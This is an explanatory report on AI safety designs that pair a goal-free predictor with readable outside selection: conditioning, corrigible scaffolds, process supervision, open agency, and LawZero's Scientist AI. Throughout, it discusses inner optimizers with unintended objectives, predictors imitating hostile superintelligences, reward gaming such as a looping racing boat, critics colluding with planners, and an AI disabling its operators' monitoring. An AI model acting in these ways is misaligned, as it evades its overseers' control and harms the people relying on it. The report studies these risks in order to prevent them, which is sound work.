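# Keeping Optimization Outside the Network as an AI Safety Strategy

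## What does it mean to keep optimization outside the network?

Keeping optimization outside the network is an AI safety strategy in which a developer trains a neural network only to predict, for example how a text continues, and leaves the search for good answers to separate software that people can read. The network supplies candidate answers and the software picks one. The software's choices never feed back into the network.

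Most large AI systems are built differently. Developers first train a network to predict text, then train it further based on how human raters or automatic tests judge its answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace misalignment (a system steering toward outcomes that its developers and users do not intend) to goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. They argue that a network can pick up human drives by imitating human text, and that further training on raters' preferences makes the problem worse.

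### Prediction, sampling and reward

A large language model begins as a predictor, a network trained only to assign accurate probabilities. The developer collects text, mostly from the internet, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression* that understanding language models properly requires considering this prediction task.

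A small program turns the network's probabilities into text without changing its weights. It draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Because this process, called sampling, is random, the same request can produce a hundred different answers. The program can also favor likely tokens more strongly by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 it uses the probabilities as they are. At temperature 0.5 it squares them and rescales them to sum to one, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are drawn with probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

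In reinforcement learning, the network acts, something scores the result, and training makes the actions behind a high score more probable. This is difficult when the score arrives late, as it often does. For example, a network might take forty steps to write a program (it reads the task, drafts some code, runs it, repairs it) and get a score of 1 or 0 only at the end. The simplest method multiplies the adjustment for every step by that final score, so step 3 becomes more probable whenever step 40 succeeds, whether or not step 3 contributed. Over many attempts, the steps that help gain more probability than the steps that don't. Other methods adjust each step by the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Either way, training reinforces an early step for what it later brings about, which never happens when a network learns to predict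 existing text. Training on the final result of a whole chain of actions is called outcome-based reinforcement learning.

### Optimizers and inner optimizers

"Optimization" can refer to training, to selection, or to a process inside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. The trained network may not be one, since it may not run any such search itself.

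A trained network may itself run a search, in which case Hubinger and his co-authors call it a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer. No programmer writes down its objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave the example of a network that learns to solve small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. A network that heads for exits and a network that heads for green arrows behave identically on those mazes, so the training score cannot distinguish them. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the first would head for the exit and the second for the arrow.

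Why would training produce a network that searches, when it could produce a bundle of good habits? The 2019 paper answers with a toy model. Let P be the optimization power that training applies, in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Let N be the number of situations the network must handle, each of which needs its own policy. Let f(x) be the amount training must spend to get a network capable of x bits of search of its own. The remainder, P − f(x), spreads thinly over all N situations, whereas the network's own search applies in full to each. Training then favours the x that maximizes

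(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, suppose that P is 1,000 bits and each bit of inner search uses up ten bits of training. With 5 situations, the best choice is no inner search, which yields 200 bits per situation. With 100 situations, a network with no inner search gets 10 bits per situation, while one that puts everything into search gets 100. The model rests on questionable simplifications, as Hubinger and colleagues concede, but it gives a reason to expect inner optimizers where tasks are varied.

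If the developer writes a strong search procedure into the surrounding software, training has less to gain from a network that does its own search. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), an early statement of this strategy, calls it "hard-coded optimization". The network supplies only the scores that the search uses. The paper does not treat this as sufficient, because the learned scores could still be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

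### One task, three arrangements

Suppose a network writes programs that sort lists of numbers, and a set of tests checks each program's output and measures its running time. A developer can combine the two in several ways.

The simplest way to use a predictor is to take one sample as it is. A scaffold, meaning ordinary code that calls the predictor and decides what to release, requests one program and releases it without running any tests. The only search happened during training, when gradient descent looked for weights that predict human-written text, including programmers' bugs. A person can read the program and the probability of each token in it, but these reveal little about why the network wrote it that way.

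The scaffold could instead draw 100 programs from the network, run the tests on every one, discard the failures and keep the fastest of the rest. This is best-of-N sampling, a form of external selection, with the tests as the selector. The search happens at run time, in code. A person can read the tests, the ranking rule, the timings and all 99 rejected programs, and can change the rule without retraining the network. How the network produced any one program is as obscure as it was with a single sample. The weights are also unchanged, so the network has still been rewarded only for prediction.

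Finally, the developer can train the network on whatever the tests reward, either by distillation, which uses the winning programs as new training text, or by reinforcement learning, which uses the test scores directly. Afterwards a single draw may do what took 100 draws before, which is one reason developers do this. The search now takes place during training and runs over weights, which are kept or changed according to the scores of the programs they produce. A person can still read the tests and the final program. But the weights now hold the effect of a great many selections, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the network learned a general skill at fast sorting or a habit that happens to pass these particular tests. Because training has rewarded the network for passing tests quickly, this is the arrangement most likely to produce an inner optimizer with an objective built around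 test scores.

### The ceiling set by the training authors

A developer who wanted only safety could take a single sample from the network and use it. But an accurate predictor generally writes about as well as the people whose text it learned from. If one programmer in fifty uses the fastest method in a given setting, an accurate predictor uses it about one time in fifty. A network that used it more often would be a worse predictor, and training would correct it.

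A developer can raise the level of the network's output somewhat by choosing the prompt. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe prompting as conditioning, meaning that the network predicts what would follow if the prompt's words had really occurred. A prompt that looks like the opening of an expert's file therefore shifts the predictions toward what experts write. Hubinger and colleagues still aim only at tasks slightly beyond human ability.

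Imitation does not strictly cap performance at the level of the best single author. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network to play chess from game transcripts and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can produce this effect. This is plausibly because weak players blunder in different ways, so a low temperature favours the sound move that many of them share. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) outlines three ways for a model to surpass its sources (skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization) and finds in a simulated setting that diverse training data helps. But low temperature helps only where the better answer is already the more probable one, so it does not help with the one-in-fifty program.

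Selection can find a correct program among a language model's samples. In an early test, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) evaluated OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on public code, on 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The problems were written by hand because solutions to existing ones were already in the training data. According to *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023), a version called Codex-S produced at least one correct program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems, or about 127 of them. Choosing among the samples by the model's own average log-probability, without tests, solved 44.5%, or about 73. The higher figure overstates what selection would achieve in ordinary use, where nobody has perfect tests, because the tests that found the correct program also defined correctness. Still, the samples often included a correct program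 that the model's own probabilities failed to identify. How much a developer gains in practice depends on how rare the good outputs are and how reliably the selector recognizes them.

### Myopic training and myopic networks

Myopic training scores each output on its own, without regard to its later effects. Training on existing text is myopic because the next line is already written and no prediction can change it. The network is therefore not rewarded for writing something dull now to make later text easier to predict. Hubinger et al. (2023) accordingly assume that a pure predictor makes each output the best prediction it can, and never takes an action like turning the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it is predicting an agent that would. Outcome-based reinforcement learning is not myopic, because an action at step 3 gets credit for its effects at step 40.

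Some methods keep optimization only partly outside the network. David Lindner, on the podcast AXRP (2025), described a method that rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of whether the step makes sense in the long run. The foresight comes from the overseer's forecast, and training never updates the weights based on the step's actual later consequences.

A myopic training signal does not guarantee a network that ignores the future. Predicting the next move in a chess game well may require working out the replies to it, as the online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out. Training also encourages language models to prepare for later tokens in a more mechanical way. The network stores intermediate results at each position that later positions can read, so training on a prediction error at position 20 also adjusts the computation at position 5. *Do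 Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) expresses the total loss as a sum of losses ℓⱼ, one for each position j, and splits its gradient into terms for the effect of the computation at position i on ℓⱼ. The terms with i smaller than j reward preparation. Deleting them makes training much more strictly myopic, because the computation at each position is then trained only to improve that position's own prediction.

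Wu and colleagues then measured how much the deletion hurt performance. In an artificial task where each answer was a sum of sine functions of the ten preceding inputs, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.0074, while strictly myopic training reached 1.26, the same as a model that always answers zero. On real text, small language models of about GPT-2's size did only slightly worse with myopic training, which suggests that what helps the current prediction mostly helps later ones too. The gap grew with scale and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

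Later work looked inside networks for plans. In the standard example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It represents "rabbit" before it starts the second line and builds the line toward that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found shorter-range planning in the Qwen-3 models. When the model is about to write "accountant", internal features for that word cause it to write "an" instead of "a" first. Only the version with 14 billion parameters did this reliably, and even the large versions seldom planned far ahead on couplets. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state of many models at the line break, but altering that state changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning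 in 23 open-weight models. It seems well established that models plan a word or two ahead, but not that they plan a whole line, at least outside a few models. Some of these models were also trained further as assistants, so they are imperfect stand-ins for pure predictors.

Planning a rhyme is very different from wanting something to happen in the world. The essay on myopia distinguishes the two by calling ordinary pretraining "consequence-blind", because it can reward thinking about later text but never rewards a prediction for its effect on anything, at least until the training text itself comes from models. Even a network that cared only about immediate reward might not take it. *Open Problems with Myopia* imagines a button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes ten points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past step 1,000 loses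 on average by pressing the button, so it refrains even though it cares only about short-term reward.

The strategy rests on the claim that training does not push a network toward goals of its own if it rewards the network only for accurate prediction, and never for the effects of its outputs. Any search for good outcomes that the system needs then happens in the scaffold, where people can read the criterion, inspect the rejected candidates and stop the search.

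## Which designs pair a predictor with outside selection?

Before Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, other researchers had designed ways to get useful work from a predictor without rewarding it for results. The designs differ mainly in where a person or program makes the choices: in the prompt, in the software around the network, at each step of a long task, or among finished plans.

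### Choosing the prompt

Hubinger and colleagues use the prompt for almost all of the selection. They aim to train a network that only predicts, rather than an agent that predicts well during training because doing so serves some other goal. They compare the network to a model of what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training data, in which people write things, websites publish them, and a program collects and filters the pages. To predict the data, the network has to model both this process and the world it records.

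The developer then supplies a conditional, usually a prompt. To get research, the developer might supply a researcher's notes from the start of a project and ask for the report written a year later. To predict the report, the network has to estimate what the researcher learned during that year, which is what the developer wants to know.

A predictor's output depends a good deal on the text it is conditioned on. When Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, which is a reasonable prediction of what such a document would say. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is an alignment research organisation), the model began a report described as a full solution. Nobody can tell from the text whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or just a likely-sounding report.

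This limitation applies to any conditional, because a developer can condition a predictor only on observations. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the security camera, a predictor of the camera's pictures gives the same output as if the diamond were still there. Similarly, a developer can ask for a solution that experts have endorsed, but not for one that is correct.

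The argument for expecting training to produce a predictor is that prediction is a simple goal. A network that already models the world needs little extra machinery to aim at accurate prediction, whereas a goal like satisfying human preferences takes many more bits to specify. An agent that hides its real goal has an advantage in training when that goal is much simpler to store than the intended one. With prediction, that gap is small, though it may not be zero, because the network also has to settle what counts as its camera in situations unlike those in training. Hubinger and colleagues think developers would probably need tools for reading the network's internals to be confident on this point.

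### When the predicted author is an AI

A prompt that calls for exceptional work also changes the network's estimate of who or what produced it. A record of an extraordinarily strong chess game almost certainly came from two people in 1990, but almost certainly came from a machine by 2022. GPT-3.5 once finished an article about the future of AI by crediting it to "an AI writer", but this is weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the model further on human ratings, which may have taught it to call itself an AI.

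A predictor becomes dangerous when the most probable author of the requested text is a powerful AI with hostile aims. Suppose a developer asks for a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated next year. Let *h* be the network's estimate of the probability that people would produce such a text by then, and let *q* be the probability that a hostile superintelligence already exists unnoticed. Such an AI could arrange for almost any requested text to appear, so the odds that it is the author are roughly *q* to *h*. With invented figures of 1 in 1,000 for *q* and 1 in 10,000 for *h*, the network should put about 91% of its probability on the AI. The network would then output its prediction of what a hostile superintelligence would write for the person reading.

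A predictor can give dangerous advice by predicting what a hostile superintelligence would write, even if no such AI exists. The training data need not contain examples of one, as long as the network can represent the possibility. The network need not be superintelligent either, since a human expert doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence would also be a dangerous adviser.

As the developer asks for more impressive work, *h* falls and *q* stays the same, so *q* sets a probability floor below which conditionals are unsafe. The approach is also somewhat circular, as Hubinger and colleagues admit. Asking the network about the future is dangerous if it predicts one full of hostile AIs, and there is less need to ask if it predicts a safe one.

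Most of their remedies try to keep the human explanation ahead of the AI one:

- The developer can condition on events that would slow AI down, such as the destruction of chip factories, an AI winter, or even a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to carry on working. This makes later AIs less probable but cannot push the risk below *q*, which concerns an AI that already exists.
- Training only on old data lowers *q* itself, since the network then estimates whether a superintelligence existed at that earlier date. The cost is a smaller and staler training set.
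- Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach the network that its camera never records AI output. A few missed documents would undo the lesson, and a hostile AI could in any case persuade people to write what it wanted.
- The prompt can describe a world whose AI developers use relatively safe methods. If the network predicts an AI anyway, it is then more likely to predict a harmless one.
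- The developer can split a problem into parts and run many modest, short-range predictions side by side. Feeding each answer into the next run would recreate the improbable leap that the split was meant to avoid.

They also consider accepting only outputs that a computer can check, such as formal proofs. They are pessimistic because almost none of the outputs people want from a powerful AI take that form, and the checker may have flaws.

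Running more predictions raises the chance that at least one will be of a hostile AI's output. If each run independently has a probability *p* of this, the first should appear after about 1/*p* runs on average. In best-of-N with *p* at 1%, a batch of 100 draws contains at least one such output about 63% of the time, and a selector that looks for impressive work might well pick it. The risk grows more slowly if the draws are not independent, for example if the network is already nearly certain whether hostile AIs exist.

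The last remedy is to limit how demanding the conditionals are. A developer can list increasingly demanding conditionals, measure the network's performance on each, and stop when performance stops rising, because going further would add risk without adding capability.

The seriousness of this hazard depends on how consistently real networks weigh possible explanations for a text. The argument treats the network as an ideal reasoner that assigns a sensible probability to every possible author. A less consistent network might imitate a hostile AI on requests that should have been safe, or it might never imitate one.

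### Can conditioning compete?

Hubinger and colleagues consider what it takes to build such a system separately from how well it works. On the first question, they argued in January 2023 that developers spent the vast majority of their computing power on pre-training, which is ordinary prediction, and that later training mostly drew out abilities the network already had. If training on human ratings only acts like a built-in prompt, their proposal is close to what AI companies were already doing. If it turns the network into something other than a predictor, companies would have to stop or change that training. Hubinger and colleagues say they do not know which is true.

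*Conditioning Predictive Models* aims for the "max human" level, which covers any task that a group of highly capable people could finish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. The network doesn't have to be an agent to make plans at this level, because it can predict people who plan. Conditioning stops working above this level, because no human could plausibly have written the output. The hope is that systems below this level will be good enough to help researchers align the next generation.

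They consider one weakness serious even below the limit. Language models do much better when they write out their reasoning, which requires breaking the problem into steps. A network that predicts a human will choose steps that suit a human, which may not be the steps the network does best. The developer could ask for a human with the network's strengths and weaknesses, but that description sounds a lot like an AI.

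### Putting ordinary software in charge

The essay *Using predictors in corrigible systems* proposes moving more of the control into code. A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or switch it off. The developer builds conventional software that calls the predictor only for things programmers cannot write by hand. The software converts each answer into a fixed format, checks it and limits what happens next. In this report's terms, the software is the scaffold and its checks are the selector.

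The essay begins with an idealized predictor whose probabilities have no systematic errors. Such a network can write the words of a character who has goals, but it can't itself work towards a goal beyond the next token, because that would mean making some tokens more probable than they should be. This follows from the definition, so the hard part is showing that a real network comes close to the ideal.

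An idealized predictor has no preference about being switched off, and the surrounding program can stop calling it. A 2015 paper on corrigibility also requires that the system otherwise maximize its programmers' objective. The essay drops this requirement on the grounds that strong maximization tends to find solutions nobody wanted. Others have proposed limiting the selector for a similar reason, for example with a quantilizer, which draws at random from the best few per cent of outputs instead of always taking the top one.

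To steer the network, the developer attaches labels to the training text and never rewards a high score. The procedure has three steps:

1. People, or another AI, grade many texts on separate qualities, such as niceness and correctness.
2. The developer trains the network to predict each text when the grades appear in front of it, including the texts with bad grades.
3. At run time, the scaffold puts the grades it wants in front of the request, and the network predicts a text that would have earned them.

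A single combined score allows trade-offs between niceness and correctness, so a request for a high total may produce a very nice but slightly wrong answer. With separate grades, the scaffold can specify each one, and can even ask for great niceness and almost no correctness. The essay's example of such a reply is a cheerful explanation that dolphins keep their thumbs inside their flippers.

Selection here is only partly external, because the graders' judgements affect the network's weights. The network learns what graders call correct, including their mistakes. The main difference from reinforcement learning is that the network is not trained to produce highly graded text unless the scaffold prompts it to.

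The essay also proposes a test for whether a real network has picked up a goal. A tester cuts many existing texts in half, has the network rewrite the second halves, and scores the originals and the rewritten versions with a range of possible reward functions. If the rewritten versions score consistently higher or lower on one of them, the network may be steering towards or away from something. Nobody can try every possible reward function, and a network that was already hiding its aims might pass. The author had not run the tests when submitting the essay.

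The largest gap in these designs is predictions that affect their own subject. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that forecasts a fall in a share price, which leads investors to sell and makes the forecast come true. Training on old text does not settle whether a network should exploit such influence. One remedy is to ask for predictions about a case in which a random number determined that nobody would read the answer. But other AIs might still anticipate the answer and act on it. Developers may also want to include the network's own output in its training data to make it more capable, which makes the gap harder to close.

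### Supervising steps, or separating roles

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, break a long task into steps that people can follow. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, a developer adjusts every part to improve the final result. At the other, people understand the steps and supervise each one based on how well it does its own job.

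One example is a system that helps a person find out whether iron supplements would help them. It clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks whether each is a randomized trial on similar people, discards the weak ones and summarizes the rest. The developer trains each step separately on human demonstrations or feedback, not on whether the final advice turned out well. A person can read the search terms, the reasons for each rejection and the summary, and can fix one step without changing the others. For larger tasks, the system can also learn to divide the problem into steps, since people can demonstrate that too.

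Ought gives two reasons for working this way. First, results are often unavailable, as with a forecast about the next thirty years. Second, a capable system trained on a measured result will eventually find ways to raise the measurement without achieving what it is meant to measure.

A system that uses external selection can still fall short of the safe end of this spectrum. In another example, a network imitates business decisions that looked sound to people when they made them, and the system chooses among several such decisions by their predicted long-term results. Ought places this system halfway along the spectrum because the selector uses a measure of results, even though the network was not trained on it.

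A developer can nearly always improve a modular system on any single measure by training all its parts together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. Ought suggests that an advanced modular system might reject such changes to itself. One reader doubted that the people running it would keep such a rule when breaking it would improve the measure, and thought it more likely that modular systems would survive because companies can reuse parts cheaply. Another reader thought scarce human supervision might be better used to specify the desired results.

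In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler divides the work among separate roles, objecting to the usual picture of advanced AI as one agent that forms plans in private and carries them out. A person states a goal as a prompt, and several generative models propose different plans. Separate critics compare and evaluate the plans, and the system discards most of them. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while independent monitors watch the results and prompt revisions.

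The plans have to exist outside the networks because another component must act on them. People can therefore read the plans too, and Drexler suggests rejecting those that come with poor explanations. Only the roles are separate, so the same very capable model could propose, criticize and execute plans. The design doesn't require any of these networks to be a pure predictor.

Readers objected that human involvement would slow the system down, and one estimated that repeated checking would require perhaps ten to twenty times as much hardware when the system runs. Another argued that a group of well-behaved components could still drift as a whole, for instance because every part of an organisation benefits from a larger budget. A further objection is that one part must be clever enough to plan something important, so the problem of controlling a powerful AI reappears inside that part. Drexler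 allows an arbitrarily capable model to fill any role, so his design depends on the critics being independent enough not to collude with the planner.

### The case against myopic training

Supervising steps without waiting for their results is a form of myopic training. Critics have argued that it is much harder than training on results and adds little safety.

A supervisor who scores each of a Go program's moves immediately has to know how good the move is, and so must play better than the program. Training the program on results is easier, because a developer only has to program the rules and record who won.

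The argument about safety is that every myopic training scheme has a long-sighted twin. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action *a* in situation *s*, and let γ be the discount factor. Now train a second network by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose that approval for an action is 10, the best next action would get 8, and γ is 0.9. The reward now is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. The action's long-run value is this reward plus 0.9 times the value of the best next action, which gives 2.8 + 7.2 = 10, the original approval. The same actions are therefore best under both schemes, and if planning ahead helps a network find them in one, it helps in the other too. Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, similarly argues that short training episodes designed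 to produce long-term optimization still make lasting goals more likely.

Critics add that immediate scoring does not protect the supervisor from manipulation. Suppose a network writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor scores each paragraph by how much it will help the book sell. To score the opening, the supervisor has to predict the rest. If the rest contains persuasive propaganda for AI, an accurate prediction exposes the supervisor to that propaganda, which may raise the score. A prediction too vague to include the propaganda would also be too vague for engineering, where the supervisor might have to judge today which bolts a rocket will need in several months.

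Defenders of myopic training accept that it may still produce a network that takes the future into account. Their main reply is that a small error in a reward for results can make a disastrous strategy the highest-scoring one. In one racing game, a boat went round in circles because this earned more points than racing. A person judging each turn would have disapproved. When a network is trained on a supervisor's approval of each step, disaster usually requires the supervisor to approve the disastrous steps one after another. Critics answer that a supervisor who notices a bad step could penalize it just as well through an ordinary reward.

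The underlying disagreement is whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences, and whether a supervisor, perhaps with AI help, can stay more capable than the network. If both are possible, myopic training has an advantage. Training on approved steps, which Lindner described on AXRP, is a practical attempt to gain that advantage.

The objection has less force against a network that only imitates, because training does not reward it for manipulating the reader. Critics concede that their case is weaker for systems that only propose ideas. But imitation still carries some risk, because a network that copies a person pursuing a goal might do so by pursuing the goal itself. Process supervision is the most vulnerable of the four designs to the objection, since it lets people reward steps for the results they expect those steps to produce. The open agency model sets no limit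 on training.

| Design | What the developer trains | What selects | What people can inspect | What training never rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning (Hubinger and colleagues) | One network, to predict its training data | The person who writes the conditional | The conditional and the outputs, but not which author the network is predicting | Any effect of a prediction on the world |
| Software around a predictor (*Using predictors in corrigible systems*) | One network, to predict text from labels | The scaffold, through the labels it requests and the checks it runs | The code, the labels, the outputs and the results of tests for hidden goals | High grades as such, or results several steps later |
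| Process supervision (Ought) | A network for each step, on demonstrations or feedback | The supervisor of each step and the fixed order of steps | Every intermediate product | The measured result of the whole task |
| Open agency (Drexler) | Planners, critics and executors, by any method | Independent critics, with human guidance | Written plans, evaluations, budgets and progress reports | Nothing is ruled out |

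## How does the Scientist AI proposal argue that its predictor stays free of goals?

A predictor of text can imitate a dangerous author, and a forecast can come true because people read it. Scientist AI tries to avoid both problems by having its predictor estimate the probability that a statement is true, whereas a language model estimates what someone would write next. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing the design. On 2 July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced the paper containing the formal safety argument.

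*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, breaks agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: intelligence (the ability to learn and reason), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (favouring one outcome over another when all else is equal, as a chess engine favours winning). The proposed system is meant to be intelligent, with limited affordances and a predictor that has no goals at all.

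### Turning text into evidence

Before training, software sorts the raw data into two kinds of record, a step that LawZero calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven results become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. For example, the dataset would contain the true statement that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, rather than the claim itself.

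The predictor has to explain why people made the claims they did. Whenever a record contains a claim, training must include the possibility that people made the claim because it is true. As an invented example, suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and that a trial reports success 80% of the time if it works and 20% if it doesn't. One positive report raises the probability to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to about 94%. Ten websites that copy the first report should barely change the figure, because they would repeat the report whether or not the drug works.

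The Scientist AI predictor is based on Bayesian inference. The developer starts with a prior, P₀, which assigns a probability to every causal model of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Conditioning the prior on the dataset gives the posterior, Pₙ, which the network learns to approximate. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available computing power, not on the effects of those answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor.

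The resulting network takes a statement and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. A user can ask the network whether a proof is valid, whereas a text predictor could only continue a document that claims to contain a valid proof. If the evidence pointed to a hidden hostile AI, an honest predictor would assign a high probability to the harm that AI might do, and the system would withhold more answers.

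The argument depends on factual statements keeping their ordinary meaning. Outside mathematics and science, the dataset contains few checked facts, so the predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning roughly "people say X". Bengio and colleagues expect the data to prevent this, because a single fact can explain claims by many people in many languages more compactly than a separate explanation for each. They present this as an assumption and suggest testing it, for example by checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They also say what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Since they don't want to start from an existing language model, a developer would have to train the predictor from scratch.

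### Explanations and the guardrail

The predictor can answer in one pass or use an Explainer, a second trained component that proposes relevant statements, such as possible causes or the steps of a proof. The predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and the system averages over several sets of statements. The Explainer does not have to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to a powerful but untrusted prover in computer science, whose suggestions are useful as long as a trustworthy verifier checks them.

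A scaffold decides what to release. It first asks the predictor for an answer, *q*, and then uses the predictor as a guardrail by asking how likely a specified harm, H, would be if it released *q* and if it released nothing. It compares the two using log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

Δ = log-odds of H if the scaffold releases *q* − log-odds of H if it withholds *q*

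If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1% (an invented figure), Δ would be about 3.7, and the scaffold would withhold the answer at any threshold below that.

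This rule treats silence as the safe choice. Where silence is also risky, as it might be in a medical emergency, the threshold needs a separate analysis. The guardrail is also designed to take consequences into account. The proposal allows this because the guardrail's criterion is written in human-readable code and the predictor's training never depends on it.

### Training that ignores consequences

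LawZero argues that accuracy alone is not a safe goal for a system that can influence what it predicts. For example, a footballer playing for Brazil could predict the World Cup accurately by forecasting a Brazilian defeat and then losing on purpose. LawZero's remedy is consequence-invariant training, which requires that none of the training objective, the rule for updating weights or the choice of which saved version to keep favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying it.

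This forbids outcome-based reinforcement learning and subtler feedback, such as deploying several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often. The predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers, because training scores such answers only against the posterior. The developer may add later observations to the dataset for a future training run, but not for the current one.

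The paper also gives a mathematical version. It uses relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when the questions are relabelled. Training is consequence-invariant if each possible update to a network is exactly as probable as the matching update to its relabelled counterpart. Bengio and colleagues prove that the honest posterior is consequence-invariant. They argue less formally that any objective rewarding particular outcomes would break the condition, and they leave open exactly how the two versions are related.

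A random walk illustrates the idea. A marker moves one place left or right along a number line at each step. Before each step, the predictor publishes the probability of a move to the right. The marker then moves right with that probability, except that forecasts below 1/4 are treated as 1/4 and forecasts above 3/4 as 3/4. Any forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore accurate, so the predictor can steer the marker without losing accuracy. For instance, it could bring the marker to +5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the marker is left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right.

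Consequence invariance rules out the predictor that aims for +5. Swapping left and right gives a mirror-image future that was equally probable under the prior, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give a move to the right from position *z* the same probability as a move to the left from −*z*. The predictor that aims for +5 forecasts a move to the right with probability 3/4 at +3, so it would have to forecast a move to the left with probability 3/4 at −3, but it forecasts a move to the right there too.

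Bengio and colleagues state two limits on this protection:

- A predictor that steers towards zero obeys the rule. Zero is its own mirror image, so pushing left from +3 and right from −3 is perfectly symmetrical.
- The protection is only as strong as the supply of symmetries. It grows with the number of relabellings that turn the target outcome into a different, equally probable outcome that the system's language can describe. The paper calls this a critical caveat and does not analyse it.

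In a variant of the example, the positions form a ring and the starting point is chosen at random after deployment. Every position then has equally probable counterparts, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer towards any particular one. Real harms rarely have this symmetry. For example, if an AI disables its operators' monitoring, there is no obvious counterpart that was equally probable beforehand.

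Consequence invariance is a requirement on the training process, not on the finished predictor, because an imperfect network will make lopsided errors. If the starting networks are balanced between left and right, consequence-invariant training is as likely to produce a predictor that steers towards +5 as one that steers towards −5. Both could still be common, so the safety argument needs a separate reason to expect them to be rare.

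### Choosing among forecasts that come true

A forecast that changes what it forecasts is called a performative prediction. The scaffold tries to release a value *q* that remains correct after release, so that

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

Here Q is the predictor's probability for statement *y* in context *x*. The "do" marks the release as an action, which can affect the future but provides no new evidence about the past.

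During training, the developer asks what the probability of *y* would be if the released answer were *q*, for various values of *q*. No learning signal passes back through the released answer, so training does not reward the predictor for answers that make themselves true. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating such hypothetical answers remains an open problem. One difficulty is that the developer can observe only what follows from the answer the scaffold actually gives.

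Several values of *q* may satisfy the equation, and in the random walk every value from 1/4 to 3/4 does, so the scaffold has to choose. Under Requirement 5.19, every selection step outside the predictor must follow explicit, audited criteria. This covers whether to release an answer, how to break ties and which of several candidate outputs to use. The criteria can include accuracy on the fixed dataset, results on a fixed set of tests, or the predictor's estimates of harm. If no value satisfies the equation, the scaffold can release one that comes close.

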